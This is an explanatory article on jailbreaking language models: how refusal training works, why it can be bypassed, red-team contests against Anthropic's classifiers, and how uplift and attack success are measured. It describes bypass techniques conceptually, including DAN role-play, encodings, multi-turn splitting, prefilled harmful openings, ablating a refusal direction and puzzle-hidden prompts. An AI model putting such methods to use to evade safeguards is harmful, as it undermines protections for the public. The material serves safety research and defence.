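# Jailbreaking language models for dangerous instructions, and what changes when models can act

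## Refusals, jailbreaks and uplift

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The companies that build the models train them to decline certain requests, such as for instructions on making a bomb or breaking into a hospital's network. This trained response is called a refusal. Since late 2022, people have kept finding inputs, called jailbreaks, that get the models to help anyway.

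Some people think it matters little if a jailbroken model gives out a bomb recipe, since libraries and websites have carried worse for decades. Others worry that a patient, knowledgeable assistant is more dangerous than a book, especially now that models can use a computer as well as talk.

### How a text predictor comes to hold dangerous knowledge

Chatbots learn about explosives during pre-training, the first and most computing-heavy stage of building a model, though nobody sets out to teach them this. Developers gather an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and run the model through it. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next would have received a slightly higher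 probability. This lowers the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true next token. The value of −ln *p* is 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, so bad guesses raise the average most.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with over 100 contributing experts, describes how a model that predicts the next piece of text billions or trillions of times during training gradually learns abstract features of the material and how they relate. A model that has learned some chemistry can more easily predict the next line of a chemistry textbook, so training tends to teach it chemistry, including the dangerous parts.

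Developers try to filter dangerous material out of their data before training. Bengio and colleagues rate filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, more so for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. But filters make errors on datasets of this size, and much of the material has both harmful and legitimate uses. Virology papers, for example, may make a model more helpful to someone planning harm, but they also make it useful to virologists.

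### Training the model to refuse

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and doesn't consistently refuse requests. Models learn to do that in post-training. OpenAI (2022) described its method when it launched ChatGPT. Human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model on these. Trainers then ranked several replies to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that scores replies roughly as the trainers would, and then used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce higher-scoring replies.

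Models learn to refuse through the same training. If the example conversations include polite refusals of dangerous requests, and raters consistently rank a refusal above a working recipe, the model becomes likely to refuse such requests. Many developers add adversarial training, in which they collect or construct jailbreaks and train the model to refuse those too.

The knowledge stays in the weights. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), notes in its catalogue of attacks that people can target this later training to recover the capabilities underneath. They often succeed, partly because of how the training works. Researchers have tried to remove the knowledge directly, a technique called machine unlearning, but Bengio and colleagues report that this has been hard to do robustly.

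Deciding what to refuse is also difficult. A health ministry and an attacker could use exactly the same words to ask about weak points in a country's plans for responding to a biological attack.

### The safeguards around the model

Refusal training is one safeguard, meaning any measure against misuse. Developers surround it with others.

The most common safeguard is a classifier, a separate model that reads the conversation and blocks prohibited content. ChatGPT had a simple version at launch, and OpenAI warned that it would miss some unsafe content and flag some harmless content. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, described a later, more elaborate design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Its researchers wrote out categories of harmful and permissible content, generated training examples from them, and trained two classifiers. One reads the model's answer as it is generated and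 can stop it partway. The other reads the user's input, mainly to catch attempts to get around the output check.

Classifiers that judged answers alone were vulnerable because a harmful answer can look innocent without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the classifier evaluate each answer together with the conversation that led to it. To save compute, a lightweight classifier screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one.

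Companies also monitor accounts and close those that show signs of malicious use. This can catch patterns that are not visible in any single message, but it can also hinder legitimate safety research. Companies can also limit access. Bengio and colleagues report that the safety framework of the Korean company Naver allows for opening a risky system only to authorised users. Such measures became more pressing in 2025, when several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

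Defence-in-depth combines several layers of safeguards in the hope that each will stop attacks the others miss. If two layers each stop nine attacks in ten and fail independently, one attack in a hundred gets past both. The rate stays at one in ten if the same attacks fool both layers, and attackers look for inputs that do.

Most of this depends on the developer running the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so there is no account to close, and users can leave out any classifier. They can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention.

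### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it was trained to refuse. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works on most prohibited questions in a field. It worries developers far more, because anyone attempting something difficult will have dozens of questions and won't want to find a new trick for each. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tested whether any single attack could get answers to all eight of their target questions, in detail comparable to what an undefended model would give. Universality is different from transferability, which is NIST's term for an attack's ability to work on models other than the one it was found on.

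Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection, as the term is used here. A third party plants text in a web page, document or email, and the text redirects the model when it reads it while doing a job for the user. For example, if someone asks an assistant to summarise the day's emails, a stranger's message might cause it to forward private ones. NIST explains that this is possible because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so text it was only meant to process can work as a command.

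Writers do not use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" consistently. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and in a note on an earlier edition of NIST's catalogue, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, he objected that the agency had done the same. The 2025 edition classes a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack", carried out by the system's primary user, and reserves "indirect prompt injection" for text planted in outside sources. The distinction matters because a low rate of successful injections is weak evidence of how well a model resists attacks by its own user.

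### The first public jailbreaks

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and admitted that it would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions". On 4 December, Willison's *A new AI game* (2022) treated getting ideas for crimes out of it as a pastime. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described a cat-and-mouse game that followed every corporate chatbot release, in which companies trained the bot never to say offensive things and journalists tricked it into saying them. He saw a precedent in the work of Redwood Research, an AI safety group that had tried to train a story-writing model to avoid violence. Clever prompting could always get round the training.

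The word "jailbreak" came from smartphones, where it meant removing a manufacturer's restrictions. The early methods for language models were mostly role-play, which exploited the model's tendency to stay in character. The best-known prompt told ChatGPT to play an alter ego called DAN, for "Do Anything Now". By early 2023, according to Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*, users had made it produce slurs and conspiracy theories this way. By April, Fortune (2023) described a small but growing community of anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors who swapped such prompts.

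Writing jailbreak prompts by hand took effort and did not scale. *LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the shift to automated methods, in which a program searches for inputs that work or a second language model repeatedly revises a failed request. Developers have since trained their models against the DAN role-play prompt, but GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that role-play still works in combination with other techniques. Its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) also found that no current system is immune to misuse.

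### "It is already in the textbooks"

One of Fortune's examples was a chatbot that explained how to pick a lock, a subject with its own books and hobby clubs. The most common objection to worrying about jailbreaks is that dangerous information is already public too. According to this argument, models learn largely from public text, so a determined person could find anything a model can reveal about weapons through a search engine or a library. Neither refusals nor jailbreaks would then change what that person can learn.

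Dangerous information is mostly available already, but a model can still make it easier to use by combining material from scattered sources and fitting it to one person's circumstances. A determined person could find the information alone, but most people who try may not. A beginner has to pick the right source out of many wrong ones and notice what it leaves out, which is often tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put in writing. A chatbot will answer follow-up questions and suggest what went wrong.

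But if the missing piece is hard to write down, a model trained on writing may lack it too. A jailbroken model may also give bad answers, as *The Jailbreak Tax* found by testing jailbreaks on questions with known answers. Settling whether models help requires comparing how often people succeed with and without one.

Policy researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk, with search engines as one of the comparisons. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes first estimating the risk without language models, using historical rates and past cases, and then estimating how much the models add.

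A model's measured uplift depends heavily on the baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) argues that the comparison need not be with the status quo, and that it should account for existing defences and how they will adapt. Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a cumulative increase. If 1% of people could succeed at some harmful task with the internet alone, and each new model added one percentage point, every release would look nearly harmless, but the rate would reach 6% after five releases.

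### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the internet and books alone. The cleanest way to measure it is a controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to one of two groups. One group gets a model and the web, while the internet-only control group gets the web without any language model. If the groups' success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₀ respectively, uplift is either the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀ or the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀, which can give very different impressions of the same result. The figures below are invented.

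| Internet-only | With a model | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4 times | 3 points | 30 |
| 40% | 60% | 1.5 times | 20 points | 200 |
| 0% | 3% | undefined | 3 points | 30 |

A headline that a chatbot makes people "four times as likely to succeed" would be true of the top row but misleading, because 96% of them still fail. The middle row has a smaller ratio but nearly seven times as many extra successes. Calling the top row's increase "only three points" can be just as misleading. If a single success could kill thousands of people, thirty more successes per thousand attempts is an enormous change.

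Uplift is also hard to measure when success is rare. Suppose each group has 50 people, and the true success rates are 1% without the model and 4% with it. There is a 61% chance that nobody in the control group succeeds, which leaves the ratio of success rates undefined, and a 13% chance that nobody in the model group succeeds. A trial that finds no uplift may therefore have been too small to detect it.

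Uplift is also different from risk. Expected harm is roughly the number of people who try, times their chance of success, times the damage a success does. Uplift concerns the chance of success. A model could raise the risk without improving that chance, by encouraging more people to try. Even a large uplift may add little risk if hardly anyone wants to attempt the task.

All of this assumes that a person reads an answer and then does the work. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal. Software around the model carries out each action it writes, such as a search or a command, and feeds the result back as new input. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent by its ability to plan, adapt and interact with its environment "with little to no human oversight", and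 a companion report on risk management calls agents a rapidly growing source of risk. GAO's example is a system that both writes and sends phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords.

There are three questions to examine using the evidence. Do safeguards fail when people try to defeat them? When safeguards fail, do the model's answers help anyone do what they could not have done with a search engine? And what further help does the model provide if it can carry out the work itself?

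## Why trained refusals can be bypassed

Training a model to refuse does not remove what it learned earlier. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why a model trained to refuse can still be jailbroken. The first is competing objectives, where a request makes the model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model understands a kind of input that its refusal training never covered. Researchers were still building on both ideas in 2026.

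### Competing objectives

Training rewards a chat model for predicting plausible text, following instructions and refusing prohibited requests. These goals rarely conflict in ordinary use. A jailbreak makes them conflict by surrounding a prohibited request with harmless-looking instructions that are hard to follow while refusing. Because training penalises the model for ignoring harmless instructions, it becomes more likely to answer. Once a reply has started in a cooperative tone, a refusal is unlikely to follow, because ordinary text seldom changes direction so abruptly.

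To check this, Wei and colleagues took 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming (authorised attempts to find a system's weaknesses by making it fail) and added instructions that made the usual kinds of refusal awkward. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, answered a quarter of the requests. When the researchers reversed the instructions so that they no longer got in the way of refusing, it answered none, so adding extra text was not enough by itself to bypass the refusals.

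Part of the conflict comes from the training formula. OpenAI's published method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score when a reply moves too far from the base model. This penalty lowers the score for refusing when the base model would almost certainly have carried on. Wei and colleagues conclude that more data or a bigger model won't remove the conflict, because it comes from what the training optimises. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) looks for the same conflict inside open models, and attributes one kind of jailbreak to the model's inherent tendency to continue a text coherently.

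### Mismatched generalisation

Pre-training text includes rare languages, file formats and ways of encoding text. Safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly in ordinary prose. A model can therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

This problem can get worse as models improve. When Wei and colleagues encoded their requests, OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them. Its successor, GPT-4, was capable enough to read them, and it answered about a third.

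Training a model to refuse known jailbreaks can leave it vulnerable to others. Anthropic seems to have trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role-play, and it refused every role-play attack in the study. It even refused a harmless request presented as the same kind of role-play. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other methods worked. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that techniques a model resists individually can succeed in combination. Developers can't train against every combination, because the number of combinations grows far faster than the number of techniques.

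Wei and colleagues therefore argued for "safety-capability parity", the principle that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A less capable filter would miss a harmful request written in an encoding that only the model can decode.

Both causes are still hypotheses, though well-supported ones. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' weights and training data private, so Wei and colleagues could confirm their account only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls their account a prominent hypothesis and adds that researchers still don't sufficiently understand why safeguards fail under particular attacks. The two categories are also broad enough to fit almost any successful jailbreak after the fact. Studies of what happens inside open-weight models test the explanation more rigorously.

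### The first few words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a reply safety training has its effect. They took harmful answers and compared, token by token, the predictions of a chat model and of the base model it came from. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)],

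where P and Q are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to each possible next token x. The divergence is zero where the two models agree. Suppose the chat model gives 96% to a word that opens a refusal and the base model gives it 10%. If one lumps all other words together, the divergence is about 2.05.

For both Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the chat model's predictions diverged from those of a model that had never learned to refuse. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, when the predictions were close.

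The researchers also started the base models' replies with a stock refusal phrase and let the models continue. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful replies to 330 harmful instructions fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A few words of refusal reduced harmful replies nearly as much as safety training does, because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

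Training makes this shortcut likely. People who write example conversations don't write answers that give half a recipe and then stop to apologise. Reinforcement learning doesn't supply these examples either, because it scores the model on its own replies. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never begins a harmful answer, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

Anything that gets the model past the opening of its response can therefore defeat the refusal. When Qi and colleagues wrote the beginning of a harmful answer for the model, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over half as they supplied more of the answer. This dependence on the opening also helps explain why a little retraining can remove refusals from an open-weight model.

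It also suggests a remedy. Training a model on examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals often made it more robust to common attacks. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that, with a suitable probe, the model's internal signs of harm become clearer as a harmful reply goes on. The information needed to stop is therefore present, but ordinary safety training makes little use of it once the reply is under way. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow.

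### One refusal switch or several

At each step, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called activations. The list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to concepts. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that one such direction controls refusal. The researchers found it by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. When they removed this direction, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely stopped refusing. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests.

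Jailbreaks do not all work by lowering the same quantity, so a developer cannot catch every one by monitoring that quantity alone.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found several that work independently of one another, and also cones of directions. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basic directions in which no weight is negative and at least one is positive. Any direction in the cone can control refusal, so there are infinitely many refusal directions.

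Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations whether an attempt would succeed. On methods included in their training, the probes were right at least 70% of the time for all five models, and over 80% for three of them. On a method left out of their training, they often did worse than guessing, except on Mistral's model, which had little safety training. Non-linear probes, which can detect patterns that no single direction captures, also gave the researchers more reliable control over the model's behaviour than linear ones did.

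Still, pushing a model along the single direction does change whether it refuses, and any rival account has to explain that. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) offer the best reconciliation so far in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They compared refusals of harmful requests with other kinds, such as declining because a question is incomplete or because the model lacks the ability. They extracted eleven clearly different directions, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Yet pushing the model along any of them had almost the same effect, making it refuse more of everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model phrased its refusal. Removing the safety direction left 30–50% of refusals in the non-safety categories intact.

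So a single change to a model's activations can strengthen or weaken refusal, even though many parts of the model contribute to it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) connects this finding to the work on opening words. In small models, the best single direction separated refusals from answers with a score of 0.727, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe that used all the activations together reached about 0.85. Refusal was spread widely through the models' representations, and the only compact weak point the study identified was the start of the reply.

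Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be separate processes. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Other jailbreaks may work differently. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the possibility that different strategies strengthen or suppress different concepts, and that a strategy that works for requests about violence may fail for requests about cyberattacks.

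On balance, the evidence suggests that jailbreaks work through several mechanisms rather than one. For defenders, the most important result is probably that Kirch and colleagues' probes failed on unfamiliar attacks, since new attacks are the ones that matter. But nearly all of this work used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and nobody outside the companies can check whether the findings apply to their models.

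### Families of technique

People have published dozens of jailbreaking methods, but many of them exploit the same few weaknesses.

Role-play, as in the DAN prompt, and persuasion rely on competing objectives, because refusing would mean breaking character or being unhelpful.

Jailbreaks that use unusual languages or encodings exploit mismatched generalisation. The model can still interpret the request, but the request looks unlike the examples on which the model was trained to refuse.

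Attackers can use long conversations to bypass refusals, which developers have often tested one message at a time. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites research in which refusals became unstable over long exchanges, in ways that single-message tests don't reveal.

Automated searches for inputs that bypass refusals exploit shallow safety training. Qi and colleagues argue that shallow training makes the search easier because an input only has to change how the reply begins.

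Splitting a request across several messages exploits safeguards that judge each message separately. *LLM Censorship* (2023) points out that permitted answers can add up to a prohibited one. No single exchange has to contain anything a filter should block, so these attacks are hard to stop without also refusing many innocent questions.

Real attacks often mix these families, and combinations were among the strongest attacks that Wei and colleagues tried. Jailbreaks also often transfer between models, which *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) takes as a sign of shared weaknesses. This is compatible with the finding that different methods depend on different internal features. Each model can have many gaps, and the same gap can appear in several models because companies train them in similar ways.

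### A proof about safety training

Several teams have tried to prove that some bypass will always exist. Their theorems concern different safeguards and depend on different assumptions.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied safety training itself, with no filter around the model. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

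P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved part before anyone has typed anything. Safety training can make α tiny. But a model adapts to the text in front of it, so each sentence typical of P₋ shifts weight towards P₋, much as evidence shifts the odds in a bet. If every such sentence raises the logarithm of the odds by at least β on average, the bad part catches up after roughly ln(1/α)/β sentences. The full theorem guarantees a prompt of length

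(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4],

where ε is how far short of the bad part's behaviour the attacker is willing to stop.

Making the bad behaviour rarer gives little protection, because the length of text an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. With β = 5, at the low end of the team's estimates, a developer who made the behaviour a million times rarer would force the attacker to add only about three sentences, since ln(1,000,000)/5 is 2.8. Generating several replies and showing only the best one also helps little, because it too adds only a logarithmic term. Conversation gives the model some protection, because its own well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊ and the attacker has to supply more text to outweigh them.

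The theorem assumes that α is above zero, so it would not apply if training removed a behaviour completely. It also assumes that the two parts are different enough to tell apart. In tests on Llama 2, the model's behaviour shifted after about three sentences, close to the prediction. But the traits tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are attitudes a model can adopt without knowing anything new. Instructions for difficult chemistry also have to be correct, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

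### Proofs about filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attacker can get a harmful request past a filter that reads the user's input before the model does, if the filter runs much faster than the model. Filters usually do, to save money and time. The attacker hides the request in a time-lock puzzle that only the model has time to open. These puzzles come from cryptography and let someone lock a message quickly so that opening it takes a known, large amount of computation. The attacker can also make the disguised input indistinguishable from an innocent one to any filter that fast, so the filter can't simply block everything that looks like a puzzle.

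According to the theorem, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model that no such filter can protect. The team built that model for the purpose, designing it to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds, and conceded that its behaviour may be "contrived". They answered this objection with experiments in a later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026). Simple disguises raised the share of jailbreak prompts that got past the filter Llama Guard from 34% to between 66% and 88%. The disguises made much less difference to ShieldGemma, a smaller filter that had already let through 79%.

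A separate theorem covers filters that read the model's answers, and it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But it depends on harm that neither the filter nor the model can detect in the time available. The team's example is a business plan that contains a subtle recommendation to exclude certain customers. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to detect. An openly written bomb recipe is much closer to that case, so this theorem is less relevant to dangerous instructions than the one about inputs.

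Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) concluded that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology, which is more than the theorems prove. The theorem on input filters doesn't apply to a filter about as powerful as the model, and neither theorem covers safeguards that read the model's internal activations. Proving that some model defeats every fast filter also doesn't prove that every model does.

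*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) calls a filter perfect if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given text breaks it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action is not, for the same reason that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop. Any filter for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes.

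The infinitely many mistakes may matter little in practice, because they could all be in texts that hardly anyone would ever produce. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden output while wrongly blocking an arbitrarily small share of permitted ones, though no general method finds it. Real chatbots also have a maximum output length, so their possible outputs are finite in number and a perfect filter exists in principle, but the proof gives no practical way to build one.

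### Whether a bypass is cheap to find

Together, the proofs rule out a general guarantee of safety. They don't establish how long an attacker will need, which can matter more, because a safeguard that a specialist can bypass in a week can still stop most attackers.

Judged by how easy an attack would be, Wolf and colleagues' result is the most worrying of the three, because their proof includes a practical way to build the prompts and it worked on a real model. However, they had a second model that they had already tuned to behave badly. Ball and colleagues' disguised prompts are also easy to make, but the proof guarantees success only against the model built to decode them. Amer and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem doesn't determine how likely an attack is or how much effort it takes.

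Research on actual safeguards also gives reasons to think bypasses exist without showing how hard they are to find. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a mathematical check of whether three toxic-language classifiers, trained by its authors, would block everything within certain regions of harmful content. The check found holes in every configuration. A hole in that mathematical space may not correspond to any sentence a person would write, let alone one that is easy to find. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) argues that closing the routes from refusal to answer can, under some conditions, make a model less useful, which is a reason to expect developers to leave some open.

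Average accuracy doesn't show that a model is safe either, because attackers choose their inputs. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss per use, which is the product of the share of uses that are hostile, the chance that a hostile user gets a forbidden output past the filter, and the smallest loss such an output causes. If one use in a million is hostile and one hostile use in ten succeeds, a service with a billion uses a day would let through a hundred forbidden answers daily, however well it handled everyone else. Making bypasses harder to find lowers that number, even if it never reaches zero.

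The difficulty of finding a jailbreak varies widely. In 2023 Wei and colleagues tried 28 attacks on 32 requests, and at least one attack worked on each request. By contrast, AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* reports that red-teamers spent thousands of hours on an early version of Anthropic's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. When Anthropic opened a later version to the public in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge after five days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

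## Tests of how well safeguards hold

Researchers can measure how hard a safeguard is to defeat, but their results depend heavily on how they run the test. In the basic procedure, they write a list of prohibited questions, put each one to a model using a set of attacks, and have a grader decide which replies give prohibited help. The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts.

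*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one of the broader comparisons, tested nine models with 17 published attacks on 160 questions, ten for each of 16 kinds of prohibited content. For every model, at least one attack succeeded on 55% or more of the questions. One attack, which starts from a hand-written jailbreak and repeatedly alters it at random, succeeded on 87% of questions on average, and on every question with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model.

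They then tried the attacks against eight defences. A filter called PromptGuard could cut that attack's success rate to zero, because the attack's prompts all look alike. Attacks that reword the question in varied, natural language after each failure were harder to stop, and two still succeeded more than 15% of the time with all eight defences running. So an attack's success rate against an undefended model is a poor guide to how well it will work against a defended one.

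Some of the answers a test counts as successful attacks are ones the model would have given anyway. When Chu and colleagues asked their questions without a jailbreak, Meta's Llama 3 answered 39% of them. With three popular jailbreaks copied from the internet, it answered only 0% to 2%, probably because Meta had trained it to reject those prompts.

Results also depend on which questions a test asks. AdvBench, an older list of 520 questions that many studies still use, has more than 20 about bombs. Some are nearly identical, so a model that refuses one will probably refuse them all. Tseng and colleagues wrote LJ-Bench partly to avoid this. Its 630 questions cover 76 types of crime, drawn largely from Californian law. The team tested 16 models on them with up to ten attacks, using about 242,000 queries in all. Attacks worked better on questions about crimes against society than on those about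 crimes against individuals.

A model could also score perfectly on any of these tests by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that gives credit for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.

### How the grader changes the result

The crudest grading method searches each reply for stock refusal phrases and counts any reply without one as a successful jailbreak, even if it sounds cooperative but contains nothing useful. Most recent studies have a second language model judge the replies. Chu and colleagues checked both methods against human labels and found them useful but far from ideal, so they had GPT-4 Turbo assess each reply on three separate criteria.

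People don't fully agree on what counts as harmful. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) had native speakers of nine languages label 100 replies each to check the model they used as a judge. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), ranged from 0.70 for Bengali to 0.86 for English, so a gap of a few points between two models may mean nothing. The same study found that one jailbreak got none of 200 harmful requests past Claude Sonnet 4 in English, but nearly half of them in the worst of nine other languages.

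Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* shows that the measured success of jailbreaks can depend heavily on how strict the grader is. The company paid outsiders to attack Claude using ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A grading model compared each answer with a checklist of the information that a version of Claude without safeguards would give. Nine of the 113 submitted reports succeeded on more than six questions when an answer needed only half of the unguarded model's score to count, but none succeeded on more than five when it had to match that model's detail. Many of the best-scoring reports had also exploited weaknesses in the grader more than in the safeguard. Participants had reworded questions until they were practically harmless, or elicited very long answers that scored points through length.

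The sample of attacks can matter even more. About 14% of a sample of prompts from this contest succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training alone, but 86% of the prompts in a later automated test succeeded against a newer version of the same model. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. Anthropic had removed from the automated test any prompt that failed even on a model without safeguards, and its grader required answers to meet only a quarter of the checklist. In the contest sample, participants had changed the questions so much that only about 16% of the prompts succeeded against the model without safeguards.

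A single success rate also leaves out how much harm a successful attack makes possible. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes a severity scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The scale scores a jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easily people can use it, much as security researchers score software flaws.

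### Repeated attempts

A 1% success rate sounds reassuring until one remembers that an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. With 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 95%.

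Real attempts are not independent. Suppose the 1% average comes from one question in a hundred that the model always answers and ninety-nine that it never does. Someone who needs an answer to one particular question would then have only a 1% chance of getting it, even after repeating the same attack a hundred times. But attackers learn from failure, which makes later attempts more likely to work.

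Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* gives some idea of how much persistence helps attackers. The company, which sells AI security products, attacked 15 models with single messages and then with conversations in which the attacker could build on earlier replies. Conversations raised the success rate from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro. Three versions of Amazon's Nova resisted conversations better than single messages, so one cannot calculate a model's conversation rate from its single-message rate.

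Account bans limit how many times an attacker can try. If a company closes an account after five failed attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 4.9% chance of succeeding before losing the account. Raising that chance to 63% takes 100 attempts, which requires twenty accounts. The ban's value therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account and whether the company notices the failures.

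Public contests usually leave out the monitoring and updates that can protect a real service. In Anthropic's February 2025 challenge, 339 people had more than 300,000 chats with a model guarded by classifiers, almost 900 each on average. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge. It pointed out that on its real service it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers if it found a weakness.

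### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more about this defence than most companies publish about theirs. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and prohibited subjects. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A model without refusal training writes the classifiers' training examples. Anthropic then translates and paraphrases these and adds known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers also learn from disguised examples. After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more innocent users.

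Anthropic made its prototype very strict for the ten-question contest. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered in even half the detail of an unguarded model, though the company paid $95,000 in total, mostly for partial successes. One apparent winner benefited from a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

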